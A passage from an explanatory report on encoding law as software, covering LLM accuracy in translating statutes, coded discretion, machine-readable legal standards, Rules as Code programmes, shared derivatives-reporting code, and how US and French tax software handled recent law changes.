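Code that runs can still be wrong. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1, an older model, turned French tax law into syntactically valid Catala code 88.8% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure whether the code calculates the tax correctly. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), models turned legal reasoning problems into code for a logic solver. After a round of fixing, all of Claude's programs ran, but 25.5% of its answers were wrong.

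Models seem to make errors similar to those of human coders when they translate law into code. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) cites work in which models coded the EU's data protection law and failed mostly in choosing how to represent its concepts, less often in the logic. The paper compares different codings of a law by the decisions they produce. This is a better test than comparing their text, because two very different programs may reach the same decision for every applicant.

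Even comparing decisions requires a standard of correctness, and researchers often use their own reading of the law. Bae had four language models translate the Korean rules into code, then scored the code against the companies' disclosures and against Bae's own reading. Giving a model the right provisions helped less when the standard was the disclosures. This part of the study was exploratory, and Bae notes that the result follows partly from how the comparison was built. But an agency that checks a model's code only against its own lawyers' interpretation could easily overestimate how good the code is.

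### Can discretion be coded?

Some legal questions have no answer until somebody considers the individual case. Suppose the legislature adds a sentence to the invented benefit: "The agency may pay a student without a child if refusal would cause serious hardship." The argument that nobody can code this power runs roughly as follows:

1. Discretion requires the decision-maker to weigh the circumstances of the particular person.
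2. Hand-coded rules respond only to circumstances that a programmer listed in advance.
3. No list can include every circumstance that might matter.
4. In some cases, therefore, the program will ignore something that the decision-maker had a duty to weigh.
5. A program that decides those cases has replaced the discretion with a fixed rule that the legislature never passed.

The first premise is close to a definition, but it allows more automation than it may seem to. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a ministry with discretion over investment grants had a policy of refusing them for any item that cost less than £25. The House of Lords accepted the policy, provided the ministry was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An agency with similar discretion can decide most cases by rule if it remains willing to listen in this way.

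The second premise is true of hand-coded rules but not of every trained model. A language model can respond to a fact in an applicant's letter that no programmer thought of. An objection to letting the model decide needs a different basis, such as whether the legislature gave the power to an official or whether anyone can check the model's reasons.

There is good evidence for the third premise. Escher and colleagues had teams code a bankruptcy provision that lets courts cancel student loans if repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Six of the nine teams without a lawyer wrote programs that just asked users whether the phrase applied to them. Five of the six teams that included a lawyer replaced the courts' tests with stricter ones that were easier to code. Many, for instance, turned a "minimal" standard of living into the federal poverty line, although courts have canceled the loans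 of people above it.

The way officials use a power can also change over time. Bae examined German rules that require hospitals to perform a minimum number of certain procedures. Insurers can challenge a hospital's entitlement if they have "justified substantial doubts". Over four years of decisions, the share of hospitals below the threshold that were still entitled rose from 34% to 64%, so a program based on the first year's decisions would soon have been out of date.

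The usual reply is that software can leave the choice to a person. For a childless student who reports hardship, the program can return "refer to a caseworker" instead of "pay" or "refuse". Florida's benefits system did something like this. Workers interviewed applicants by telephone to decide whether hardship justified extending their cash aid, then entered the decision. Software can also help with the choice by showing the result of each option. *Programming Languages and Law* describes s(LAW), a language that returns several answers depending on how someone resolves an ambiguity or exercises discretion.

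This reply refutes the broad claim that a statute with a discretionary power can't be written as software. It doesn't refute the fifth step, because a program that refers a case hasn't decided it. The program must also identify which cases to refer using another list written in advance, so the third premise applies again.

Citron gives examples of both problems. Some Medicaid systems paid a medical provider for ten services out of twelve because state policy normally covered ten. The provider had to ask for exceptional circumstances to be considered. A clinic's billing office probably knows to ask, but many benefit applicants don't. In 2005, Florida's online application had no option for a relative claiming on behalf of a child. Staff couldn't correct this because the online form was the only way to apply.

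An agency can reduce the problem by telling applicants that they can ask for a human decision, whatever the program concludes, and by providing one when they ask. But this takes staff, and governments often automate to reduce staff. Citron warns that agencies may abandon policies that call for judgement because they are hard to automate. This difficulty also makes some short amendments expensive to carry out. When a legislature changes "must" to "may", as Australia's did for some benefit cancellations, the agency needs people to make the decisions as well as new code.

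## Publishing law in machine-readable form

When a benefit limit changes, the benefits agency, the charities that advise claimants and their software suppliers each have to read the amendment and translate it into their own code. They repeat the same work and may reach different results. A government could do part of this work once and publish the result for everyone. How much time that saves depends on what the government publishes.

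### Three levels

The simplest option is to publish the ordinary text with labels that software can read. Akoma Ntoso is an international standard for doing this with statutes, parliamentary papers and judgments. It uses XML, a format that wraps each piece of text in a named tag. Vergottini (2026), in *Akoma Ntoso*, presents 33 documents that AI converted to the format, from the Code of Hammurabi to the constitution of Kenya, to show that it can handle almost any legal tradition. In simplified form, the amended first section of the invented benefit might look like this:

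```
<section number="1" from="2027-07-01">
  A person is entitled to the benefit for any month
  in which their income is no more than 2,200.
</section>
```

Software can use the tags to fetch Section 1 as it stood on any date, or to alert everyone who follows that section when it changes. This makes it quicker to notice a change in the law, which is the first step in updating a system. Britain already aims to put new legislation online within 24 hours of printing it, but even with fast publication, an agency still has to identify which of its programs depend on the amended section. The tags record only where the sentence belongs and when it applies, so they can't be used to determine whether someone earning 2,100 qualifies.

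LegalRuleML, a standard from the same body, OASIS, represents the content of a rule. It records who must, may or must not do something, under what conditions, and which rules override others. Again in simplified form:

```
Rule 1 (Section 1, from 2027-07-01)
  IF   the person's income for the month is at most 2,200
  THEN the agency MUST pay the benefit

Rule 2 (Section 2) OVERRIDES Rule 1
  IF   the person is a full-time student
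       AND does not care for a child
  THEN the agency MUST NOT pay the benefit
```

The last line involves a legal choice, because "not entitled" could mean that the agency must refuse to pay or only that it has no duty to pay. LegalRuleML can record both readings and the source of each. A formal version like this shortens the work of interpreting and specifying the rules, at least for users who accept the government's reading. It can't calculate anything by itself, so a programmer still has to connect it to software that can apply the rules.

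Executable law goes one step further and computes an outcome from a person's facts. OpenFisca, the open-source tool with dated parameters, works at this level:

```
income_limit:
  2020-01-01: 2000
  2027-07-01: 2200

entitled(person, month) =
  income(person, month) <= income_limit(month)
  and not (student(person, month)
           and not cares_for_child(person, month))
```

An organisation that can use this code directly has much less to write after an amendment, and it can test faster if the government publishes its test cases. But the formula can't run until someone decides how to convert weekly wages into monthly income, which the other two levels can leave open.

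A government also has to choose a rule language. In *About rule languages and interoperability*, Colpaert (2026) quotes Robert Kowalski and Miguel Calejo, who complain that standards bodies, logic programmers and Rules as Code projects all use different languages, which makes coded rules hard to compare or reuse. Kowalski and Calejo propose Logical English, a restricted form of English that people can read without training and a computer can run. Without a shared language, a payroll company that works in several countries might have to support a different one in each.

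### From the British Nationality Act to Rules as Code

Kowalski has worked on this problem for 40 years. In 1986 he, Marek Sergot and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act as a logic program. Given the question of whether someone was a citizen, the program could work backwards to the facts needed to answer it. It was academic research on a statute that Parliament had already passed, and it had no official standing.

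In early 2018, a New Zealand government team of tax officials, a policy analyst, legislative drafters and a software developer spent three weeks trying to code two existing statutes, one on rebates of local property taxes and one on holidays. Digital.govt.nz's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* (2018) concluded that it is difficult to code a law whose drafters didn't have code in mind, and recommended that drafters and developers work together from the start. It also noted that owners of hard-coded systems depend on someone telling them when the law changes, and then have to translate the law into code all over again.

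The New Zealand team called its proposal Rules as Code. A government would publish an official coded version of a rule beside the text, and ideally write the two together. Mohun and Roberts (2020), in *Cracking the code*, brought the idea to a much wider audience through the OECD. They thought the approach best suited to prescriptive rules that many people use repeatedly. They expected faster services and more consistent decisions, but found only limited experiments and no large programme in routine use. They left open the code's legal status, how governments should manage its versions, and how to find and correct its errors.

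New South Wales soon tried the approach on a real regulation, coding its Community Gaming Regulation 2020 in OpenFisca. The first product was an online questionnaire that tells charities and businesses whether they may run a raffle, a bingo game or a trade promotion, and whether they need a permit. iTnews' *NSW govt makes its first regulation machine-readable* uses "machine-readable" loosely, as many officials do, since the state had produced executable law. The project covered only one regulation, when the state had more than 1,100 Acts and 600 regulations.

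### What is running now

The Australian federal government has since built a service that any agency on its shared website platform, GovCMS, can use. An early trial in 2022 coded vaccination rules, including who needed a vaccine for work. According to Salsa Digital's *GovCMS Rules-as-Code Proof-of-Concept Whitepaper* (2022), OpenFisca held the calculations and parameters while separate software ran the web pages. An agency can therefore change a rule without rebuilding the site.

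GovCMS's *Rules as Code (RaC)* reports that 13 agencies produced 16 prototypes over 18 months in 2024 and 2025. The production version of Australia's new federal service followed on 27 August 2026, according to The Drop Times' *GovCMS Makes Rules as Code Available in Production*. In its announcement, GovCMS named one live use, an eligibility checker that tells agencies whether they can join GovCMS. It was still inviting agencies to propose others. The New South Wales gaming questionnaire has had more contact with the public, and GovCMS's *Introducing Rules as Code* listed it as in use in June 2025.

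Germany's federal government, states and municipalities plan to start a three-year trial in early 2027 under the name "Law as Code", with a shared workspace for coding rules and training for the officials who draft them. *Gesetze als Programmcode* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the state of Thuringia has been testing a mix of rule-based logic and AI on building permits since October 2025. The ministry says the system has successfully checked several dozen applications. Officials are to keep handling cases that involve discretion.

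Austria is further behind. According to News.at's *Law as Code* (2026), a parliamentary committee approved a resolution on 30 September that asks the government for a report on the idea but sets no deadline. An earlier pilot, which tried to automate parts of an EU regulation, ran from 2022 to 2024 and is now inactive.

Abu Dhabi has worked with OpenAI to deploy a system that converts government policy into machine-readable rules for checking compliance, according to The Datatech Times' *OpenAI and Abu Dhabi launch machine-readable government platform* (2026), which drew on OpenAI's announcement. If language models become reliable enough at this, governments may be able to encode their existing law without waiting for drafters to rewrite it.

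### What happens on an amendment

Programmes differ in how they handle amendments, and much of the procedure is still being designed. Suppose the invented benefit has an official coded version, and the legislature is considering the bill to raise the limit to 2,200 from 1 July 2027.

A drafter first looks for the code that depends on Section 1. The Computer-Readable Legislation Project (CRLP) in Jersey's legislative drafting office favours tagging every coded rule, and even individual conditions, with the provision it comes from, so that editors or software can find what needs updating. The drafter and a programmer then add the new limit and its start date to the code and test it with examples. Someone earning 2,100 should get nothing for June and the benefit for July. If an example reveals a gap in the wording, the drafter can still correct the bill.

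The legislature votes on the text of a law but, under most proposals, not on the code, so someone else has to approve the code. In GovOps, for example, a demonstration program that no government runs, each new threshold is a separate dated record with a legal citation and a reason, and it needs two approvals. A drafter and a policy official from the benefits agency would be sensible approvers. They may have to work quickly, because a late compromise in the legislature could change a threshold from 2,200 to 2,150 after the team has finished its tests.

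Organisations can receive the new version in two ways. With an application programming interface (API), an organisation's software sends an applicant's details to the government's server and gets an answer. Every connected organisation then gets the new limit on 1 July without doing anything. The other way is a software library, which each organisation installs on its own machines. If the government releases the new limit and its start date in May, an organisation that installs the update in June will switch on 1 July, but until it installs the update it will keep applying the old limit.

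An API works less smoothly when an amendment requires new information. If the legislature set a higher limit for people with disabilities, a form that didn't ask about disability wouldn't collect the information the API needed. Mohun and Roberts describe how New South Wales planned for this with a form builder that fetches the necessary questions from the API. An organisation with its own forms would still have to change them by hand.

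The main weakness of publishing official code is that private copies can go out of date. GovCMS has published its eligibility rules for anyone to inspect and reuse, which makes them easier to check. But a company that copied the official code for the benefit in 2026 and adapted it to its own product would keep using the old figure of 2,000 until it merged the new version. The government might not know the copy existed. Companies that had written their own code from the text of the law would be no better off than they are today.

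A central service also spreads mistakes. If the programmer typed 2,020 instead of 2,200, every connected agency would refuse the same people at the same time. Someone would probably notice the error sooner than a fault in one agency's software, and one correction would fix it for future decisions, but each agency would still have to find the people it had wrongly refused.

These programmes should shorten the lag, but none has reported measuring a shorter one. The New Zealand report predicted faster delivery but did not measure it. GovCMS reports the number of agencies and prototypes, but not the time between a rule change and an updated service. Its production release is also only a few months old. A useful test would track the same amendment through agencies that use the official code and agencies that don't, and record the day each stopped applying the old rule.

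### Which version prevails?

Nearly everyone involved agrees that the text should take precedence if it differs from the code. CRLP reports that a minority would make the code the official source of law, while most treat it as an explanation with no special legal force. The Austrian resolution keeps the text binding, and GovCMS describes its coded rules as accompanying the original. Giving the code priority would remove the conflict, but many legislators would then be unable to read the laws they pass.

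Anyone who relies on the official code still risks applying the law incorrectly. If the official formula averages wages over the year, the applicant who earns 461.55 a week is just over the limit and gets nothing. A court might later decide that the agency should have counted the wages she received each month. Every organisation that used the code would then have applied the wrong rule from the beginning, even though it did what the government suggested. The legislature could protect these organisations from penalties, but that wouldn't help the applicant unless someone also reopened her case.

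Most potential applicants will see only the program's answer. An article in The Conversation in 2020 gave the example of a tool that wrongly tells someone they can't have a welfare payment, and asked how anyone would identify the mistake and who would be liable for it. A person who accepts the answer never applies, so they have no refusal to appeal, and it makes little difference to them that the text of the law would have prevailed in court.

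### Who interprets the law?

A related objection is that official code moves interpretation from courts to drafters. Courts have the final word on what a statute means, and CRLP points out that in Commonwealth countries the government's reading doesn't bind courts. The Conversation article argued that people have a right to act on any reading that a court would uphold, even if the government has coded a different one.

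Supporters can reply that agencies already put their interpretations of the law into software, usually where the public can't see them. Colorado's benefits system applied hundreds of incorrect rules for years. If the state had published those rules with citations, a lawyer for the cancer patients could have compared them with the statute.

This is a good argument for publishing code, but it doesn't fully answer the objection to everyone using the same code. At present, an agency's program may reject a woman's claim while a charity's program indicates that she has a case. The disagreement gives her a reason to appeal, and an appeal lets a court settle the question. If both programs call the same official API, she gets the same answer from both and probably won't appeal.

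Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar who leads COHUBICOL, a research group on law and computing, is concerned that coded law fixes one reading. Written law stays open to argument after it is enacted. A father who has his daughter every other weekend can argue that he "cares for a child", and a judge can agree, even in circumstances the drafters never considered. A program that defines the phrase as at least four nights a week rules out that reading in advance. On this view, some of the ambiguity that programmers try to remove allows people to contest decisions.

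CRLP replies that code can leave an open term for a person to judge, then use the answer to choose the next question. This works well for terms that drafters recognise as open, but less well for a word like "income", which looks settled but becomes unclear when an applicant is paid weekly. The concern is therefore much more serious for code that pays or refuses automatically than for code that guides a reader through the statute.

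### Cost

Official code requires both lawyers and programmers, initially and after every amendment. GovCMS's *Turning policy in to logic*, drawing on 18 months of prototypes, recommends involving legal and policy experts continuously and starting with a small piece of law. The German digital ministry has capped a 48-month agreement for Law as Code software, support, training and help with coding at €4 million, according to BMDS's *Rahmenvereinbarung über die Bereitstellung einer Software sowie begleitender Unterstützungsleistungen* (2026). That is modest for a national government, but the cap applies to one contract and doesn't include the time of the officials who would do the drafting.

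The economic case depends on how many organisations use the result. Schmid (2026), in *Law as Code*, a presentation from the same ministry, envisages one shared reference in place of many separate implementations. Suppose each organisation would spend *c* on coding a rule itself or *k* on connecting to the official version, which costs the government *C* to produce. The official version saves money overall if

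*C* + *nk* < *nc*, or *n* > *C* / (*c* − *k*),

where *n* is the number of organisations that use it. With invented costs of 400,000 for the official version, 50,000 for private coding and 10,000 for a connection, it pays off with more than ten users. A tax rule that hundreds of payroll companies need would pass this test easily. A rule that a single agency applies may never pass it, although the government might still want to code it to find mistakes in the draft.

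Language models make the official version easier to write, but they also make it easier for private parties to code the law themselves, which reduces the work saved by sharing one version. Deciding whether the code is legally correct still takes a lot of work, which is probably the best reason to do it only once.

### Jersey's narrower approach

Jersey, a self-governing island between England and France, has tried to avoid most of these objections by coding less. Its drafting office first experimented with spreadsheet formulas to capture the logic of the island's charity law. It obtained funding for CRLP in 2022 and began the project the next year. The project aims to record a law's if-then structure, meaning the conditions and the "and", "or" and "not" that connect them, while drafters are still writing the law. The government would publish this structure with the law only as an explanation.

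Drafters can use the coded structure to test a bill on particular cases before it passes. The structure adds very little to the words of the statute, so a court is less likely to disagree with it, but it also leaves out a great deal. A coded criminal offence, for instance, wouldn't include the general defence of duress or the rule that young children can't commit crimes, because the statute that creates the offence doesn't mention either.

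Others would build on this base. CRLP gives the example of rules on how banks check new customers. The drafting office would publish the logical structure, the responsible department would add its view of what the words mean, and the regulator would add its guidance. Each bank would then combine these with its own procedures in a program for its staff. A court could more easily overturn the later additions because they depend on more assumptions.

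The separation makes clear who is responsible for each interpretation, and it lets a bank reject the department's reading while keeping the drafters' structure. It helps less with the lag, because the drafting office can publish the new structure on the day a law passes, but the bank may have to wait for the department and then the regulator before it can finish updating its program.

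## Compliance as code in finance and tax

Some banks already share one coded version of a legal rule and run it every day. They wrote the code through their trade association, and no legislature approved it. The rule requires firms to report their trades in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Regulators brought in this kind of reporting because they couldn't see which institutions owed what to whom during the 2008 financial crisis. Firms send the reports to trade repositories, companies that store the records and pass them to the authorities. A report under the current EU rules has up to 203 fields, from the identities of the two parties to the latest value of the trade.

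The programs that fill in these fields run on hand-coded rules, as do nearly all payroll and tax programs.

### Why each firm coded the same rule

Regulators publish reporting rules in ordinary language, often spread across several documents. Each firm used to read them, decide what they meant for its own trades and write its own code, then repeat the work for each country. Two banks could easily read the same sentence differently. In the EU, both sides of a trade generally have to report it, so the regulator could receive two conflicting records of one contract.

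The *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2 Viability Assessment*, published in January 2020 by a joint project of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and seven banks, surveyed four large firms about derivatives reporting. On average, they spent £3.25 million a year on staff to run their reporting and another £3.85 million on changing it. They reported to seven jurisdictions on average, and a change for one regulator meant retesting the reports to all the others. According to A-Team Insight, the Bank of England puts the cost of all regulatory reporting to the British financial industry at £2 billion to £4.5 billion a year.

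The FCA project had no cost breakdown for derivatives reports, but large firms attributed about 15% of their mortgage reporting costs to interpreting the rules and roughly two-thirds to gathering the data and producing the report. An agreed interpretation would therefore save little unless it came with code that also did some of the later work.

### How the shared version works

Digital Regulatory Reporting (DRR) is the name of both the British regulators' project and a later system from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the derivatives industry's trade body. ISDA's version is the one in use, and it has four steps.

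1. A shared data model. One bank's system may call the last day of a contract its "maturity date" and another's may call it the "termination date". The Common Domain Model, a free standard for describing trades, gives both the same name and structure.

2. An agreed reading. A working group of banks, asset managers and trade repositories goes through a regulator's rule and settles what each field requires.

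3. Published code. Programmers turn the agreed reading into code that anyone can use. The EU, for example, now wants a Unique Product Identifier (UPI) for any derivative that has no ISIN, the standard code for a traded security. In simplified form:

```
product_identifier(trade) =
  if the trade has an ISIN:  the ISIN
  otherwise:                 the UPI
```

4. Each firm's run. The firm translates its own trade records into the shared model and passes them through the code, which fills in the fields, checks them and produces a report in the required format. The firm sends this to a trade repository, which accepts or rejects it.

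When a regulator amends a rule, the group revises the code once and each firm installs the new version, but the firm still has other work to do. A bank needs UPIs in its records to use the code above. Its compliance staff also have to decide whether they accept the group's reading of the rule, because the bank remains responsible for its reports. And the shared code doesn't determine which trades the firm has to report in which country. Every firm that ISDA (2025) and the consultancy Capgemini interviewed had written that part itself. By November 2026 ISDA was inviting bids for a shared tool to do it, according to the headlines on its *Digital Regulatory Reporting (DRR)* page.

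### The British pilots

The British regulators wanted to go further and publish the code themselves, beside the text of their rules or even in place of it. At a hackathon in November 2017, participants converted a few reporting instructions into code that collected the right data from a simulated bank. A six-month pilot followed in 2018. Its prototype produced mortgage reports and calculated a ratio that measures a bank's capital, according to the Bank of England's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Phase 1* (2019). A second pilot added derivatives, using ISDA's data model, as Markets Media's *ISDA Common Domain Model Used For UK Digital Pilot* (2019) reported.

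The second pilot examined whether the approach was worth paying for. The project team concluded that it probably wasn't for mortgage reports alone. The case improved when they modelled two more types of report, and it was strongest when a regulator was about to rewrite its rules, since firms would then have to pay for new code anyway. The team also found no product on the market that met all its requirements. Some accounting reports looked especially hard to handle, because banks adjust the totals by hand in ways that central code can't anticipate.

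The team did find one good reason for regulators to write the code. If coding exposed a gap in a rule, regulators, like legislative drafters, could correct the text before publishing it. Amending a published rule is slow, and an industry group coding one can only choose a reading and hope that the regulator agrees.

### From the US rewrite to the rules of 2026

ISDA had its opportunity when regulators around the world began rewriting their derivatives rules to use common data standards. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) went live first, on 5 December 2022. ISDA (2022) opened its code to the whole market 13 days earlier, on 22 November. Firms could build on the code or compare their own reading of the rules with it. That was far too short a time to install a new reporting system, so a firm that hadn't helped to develop the code could realistically use it only for comparison.

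The EU's revision, EMIR Refit, took effect on 29 April 2024. O'Malia (2024), in *DRR the Answer to Reporting Rule Rush*, counted five jurisdictions that would change their rules within months of each other that year. O'Malia is ISDA's chief executive and was promoting its product, but the burden was real. Japan also switched in April, Britain followed in September, and Australia and Singapore changed on the same day in October.

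Canada's new rules applied from 25 July 2025 and Hong Kong's from 29 September 2025. Early adopters could reuse much of their existing code, and one firm told ISDA that it could use 92% of its DRR code for the Canadian rules. In January 2026, the Canadian regulators published new answers to common questions, including how to correct errors (S&P Global, 2026). Firms that had interpreted the rules differently had to change their code, even though the rules themselves hadn't changed.

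Regulators have since moved closer to the original British idea. ISDA's regularly updated *DRR InfoHub* (2023) reports that the Ontario Securities Commission is reviewing the code for Canada's current technical manual. ISDA and the commission are also coding the next revision together, and aim to finish before firms start testing it in April 2027. South Africa's only licensed trade repository plans to publish the country's derivatives reporting rules as code before the first report is due.

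In October 2026 ISDA also launched an AI tool that links each coding decision to the rule and the industry discussion behind it (Srinivasan, 2026, *ISDA launches AI-driven DRR traceability tool*). *A Financial Markets Revolution* (O'Malia, 2026) describes a second tool, a "translator agent" meant to read new or amended requirements and help turn them into code. Hand-coded rules that people can inspect would still produce the reports.

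### What adopters gained

In November 2025, JP Morgan, BNP Paribas, the Swiss bank Pictet and a Japanese clearing house were using the shared code, and another 15 firms were testing it. The French bank Natixis joined in April 2026, according to Mondo Visione's *Natixis CIB Adopts ISDA's Digital Regulatory Reporting Solution* (2026). The London Stock Exchange Group has built the code into a platform that processes trades for other firms. ISDA has more than 1,000 members, so most of the industry still doesn't use the code, though a few of the adopters are very large.

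The firms that ISDA interviewed took 12 to 21 months to switch in their first jurisdiction, but less than three months in each one after that. Some reported savings of up to 50%. One put the initial cost at 30% of its budget for the EU revision. All of these figures come from early adopters, most of them unnamed, and were published by ISDA, which promotes the system. Nobody seems to have compared these firms with similar ones that kept their own code.

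One bank's error rate can be roughly compared with the rate across the EU. After the EU revision took effect, the repository accepted 98.2% of the bank's reports and rejected 1.8%. The *2024 Report on Quality and Use of Data* from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, found that repositories across the EU rejected 20% of records when the new rules started, up from an average of 1.4% before. If the bank's rate was already 1.8% at that point, it did much better than the average firm. But by February 2025 the EU rate had fallen to between 1% and 2.5%, so 1.8% would have been ordinary. The shared code may have helped most in the first weeks, when other firms were still finding their mistakes.

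Acceptance is also weak evidence that a report is true. A repository checks that the mandatory fields are present and correctly formatted, so a report that gives the wrong value for a swap in the right format will pass. ESMA therefore runs further checks, including whether the two sides' reports of a trade match. The figures below come from ESMA's 2024 report and its *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026).

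| Share of EU derivatives records with the problem | Mid-2024 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides report different numbers of open trades | 34% | 20.5% | About 10–12% |
| The two sides report different numbers of open positions | 55% | 22% | About 10–12% |
| Valuation out of date | 25% | 16% | Below 5% |
| End date missing or implausible | 11% | Just over 10% | About 2% |

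Missing valuations, by contrast, rose from under 13% at the end of 2024 to more than 25% in the spring of 2025, then fell to about 10%.

The table doesn't directly measure lag, since a firm may have switched to the new rule on the first day and applied it badly. Contracts that were already open show the lag better. On the day of the change, 12 million of them, about 36% of the records, lacked information that the new rules required. A transition provision gave firms 180 days to resubmit them. ESMA saw activity surge at the start, slow over the summer and surge again just before the October deadline. In February 2025, four months after the deadline, about 2% were still in the old form. Many of these were contracts between firms in different countries.

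### The US tax law of July 2025

Tax software has to handle changes that come with much less notice than the EU gave its banks. President Trump signed Public Law 119-21, often called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, on 4 July 2025, but many of its tax cuts for individuals applied to income from 1 January. Employers had already withheld tax from wages under the old rules for six months, so even an update on the day of signing would have been half a year late.

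Some of the changes were new numbers. The standard deduction, the amount that most people subtract from their income before tax, rose from $15,000 to $15,750 for a single person. The child tax credit rose from $2,000 to $2,200. Other changes needed new logic and new data. Workers could now deduct up to $25,000 in tips and up to $12,500 in overtime pay ($25,000 for a married couple filing together). Both deductions shrink at higher incomes. Overtime pay here means only the extra half in "time and a half", and only where federal labour law requires it.

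On 7 August 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) announced that it would not change the 2025 withholding tables, which payroll software uses to calculate how much tax to take from each paycheck. It also left unchanged the W-2 (the yearly wage statement that employers give their staff), the existing 1099 forms for other income, and employers' payroll returns. The IRS wanted to avoid disrupting the coming filing season and to give businesses and tax professionals time to prepare.

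Payroll systems therefore went on withholding too much from many people, with the tax authority's approval. Take a single worker in the 12% tax bracket who earned $12,000 in overtime at time and a half during 2025. A third of that, $4,000, is the premium. With the larger standard deduction, the worker's taxable income falls by $4,750, so the old tables took

($4,000 + $750) × 0.12 = $570

more than the worker owed. The worker could get it back by filing a tax return in early 2026.

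Makers of tax-preparation software had no such reprieve, because returns for 2025 had to follow the new law. They had until the filing season opened in January 2026 to add a new form, Schedule 1-A, on which people claim the deductions for tips, overtime, car loan interest and older taxpayers. They also had to account for state income taxes. Some follow the federal code as it changes, while others follow it as it stood on a fixed date, so the same overtime could be deductible on the federal return but taxable on the state one.

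The tax program was up to date, but millions of people had to enter a number that their employers' systems hadn't recorded. The W-2 hadn't changed and had no separate place for the overtime premium, and many payroll systems stored only a total. That total might include overtime required by a state law or a union contract, which doesn't qualify. In November 2025 the IRS told employers that it wouldn't penalise them for failing to report the new amounts separately for that year, and it gave workers ways to estimate them. Someone with only a total for overtime at time and a half could divide it by three to estimate the premium.

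Withholding partly caught up with the law in January 2026. The new tables accounted for the larger standard deduction but not tips and overtime, because the IRS can't know in advance how much overtime a worker will do. It instead added the deductions for tips and overtime to a worksheet on Form W-4, which employees use to tell their employer how much to withhold. Workers who qualified for them but didn't fill in a new W-4 kept paying too much during the year. The W-2 for 2026 has separate codes for tips and overtime, which most workers will first see in early 2027, about two years after the deductions took effect.

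The IRS can move faster. After the previous big tax law was signed on 22 December 2017, the agency published new withholding tables on 11 January 2018 for employers to adopt by mid-February. But that law applied from the start of the new year. A change to the tables in the autumn of 2025 would have had to either fit a year's tax cut into the last few pay packets or apply only to the rest of the year, leaving most of the over-withheld tax to be refunded anyway. The delay was probably sensible, and it was easier to defend because the law cut taxes. If Congress had raised them, the same decision would have left workers with unexpected bills.

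### The French income-tax program

The French tax authority writes its own income-tax program. Parliament normally passes a budget law at the end of December that changes the tax on that year's income, and people start filing in April. Staff have until then to translate the new provisions into M, the authority's custom programming language, which dates from 1990. In 2025 they had only eight weeks. The government had fallen in December, the budget became law on 14 February, and online filing opened on 10 April.

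By the late 2010s, M, a simple language for writing formulas, had become too limited for French tax law. The law sometimes requires a program to run the whole tax calculation more than once with different inputs, which M can't express, so programmers had added code in C, a general-purpose language. The tax authority has published its M code since 2016, but not all of the C code, so outsiders couldn't reproduce a complete tax bill. Each workaround also made the next amendment harder to implement, and fewer people understood the old tools.

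In *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2021), Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko present Mlang, a compiler that reads the tax authority's existing M files, and a small companion language that replaces the workarounds in C. A compiler turns code that people write into code that a machine can run. They checked the results against the authority's private test cases. Mlang can also translate the program into modern languages such as Python, so others can run and examine it more easily. The authority had begun moving its production system to Mlang by the time the paper appeared.

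The researchers were wise to keep the M code, which contained 30 years of decisions that nobody had written down anywhere else. But keeping it limits how much Mlang can reduce the lag. A programmer still has to read the budget law, work out which formulas it affects and edit them, and a lawyer still can't easily check the result. Later work with Catala, a language that places code beside each article of the law, addresses that problem. The tax authority has started to write an income-tax calculation in Catala, which means redoing the translation from the law itself, a much larger job than replacing a compiler. There are no published figures on whether either project has shortened the time from budget law to working program.

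### Language models that maintain tax code

In a 2025 study of tax software, Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues proposed using language models to keep the software up to date. A model such as ChatGPT or Llama would read an IRS publication, identify what had changed since the previous year, express each change as an edit to the code and merge it into the previous year's program. They thought IRS publications suited this because the language is unusually exact.

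Later that year, *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, by some of the same researchers, tested a related system. Several copies of a model took different roles, with some writing tax software and one searching for pairs of taxpayers whose results were inconsistent with each other. Using the small model GPT-4o-mini, the system had a worst-case pass rate of 45% on complex tax tasks, compared with 9% to 15% for the larger models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 working alone. Dividing the work and testing it helped a great deal, but the resulting programs still failed too often for a tax company to sell.

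Those models are now old. In the 2026 experiment on US tax forms, which covered the first year of the new deductions, GPT-6's revised code got every return right.

That experiment had models write a program for a single year from scratch rather than maintain an existing one. A commercial program also has to keep earlier years' rules for late and corrected returns. But if a model can write a whole year's calculation cheaply, a company may no longer need to edit last year's code. It could generate a new program each autumn and leave the old ones untouched, which would remove the risk of updating one copy of a rule and missing another.

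Using a model to turn the statute into code would not remove the wait for the official documents. In July 2025 a model could have read the statute, but Schedule 1-A and the list of occupations whose tips qualify did not yet exist. Most of the lag in that case came before anyone could write reliable code.

The tests also need updating when the law changes, including those that compare pairs of similar taxpayers. In 2024 a tester could reasonably have required two workers with the same wages to pay the same tax, whether or not some of the wages came from overtime. From 2025, when the tax treatment of overtime changed, that test would mark a correct program as faulty. If a model then changed the program until it passed, the program would apply the old law again.

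### Why these fields keep up

Finance and tax software seems to follow the law more reliably than benefit software does, although no study has used the same method to measure how far all three lag behind legal changes. People usually give four reasons: the changes arrive on a known calendar, the results are numbers, test cases exist, and mistakes bring penalties. Failures in finance and tax suggest that some of these reasons matter much more than others.

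A calendar clearly helps in tax, and the system struggled when Congress ignored it in March 2021. With the filing season under way, a new law exempted up to $10,200 of unemployment benefit received in 2020 for households below an income limit. Millions of people had already paid tax on the money. The IRS had to correct about 14 million returns and send nearly 12 million refunds, worth $14.8 billion, and it finished only in January 2023. But notice isn't enough by itself. EU firms had 18 months and detailed guidance to prepare for the derivatives rules, and repositories still rejected a fifth of the records at the start. Some repositories weren't ready either and delivered important functions late. Firms told the FCA project that their speed depended largely on how complicated their internal data were. Extra time doesn't fix that unless firms use it to clean up the data.

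Numerical results are easier to compare than written reasons, but they aren't necessarily easier to get right. In 2016 Britain introduced tax-free allowances for dividends and savings. The law let people set their allowances against different kinds of income in whichever way reduced their tax most. The tax authority's own online calculator didn't always find the best combination, even though every input and output was a number and the rule had a fixed start date. The authority told some of those affected to file on paper.

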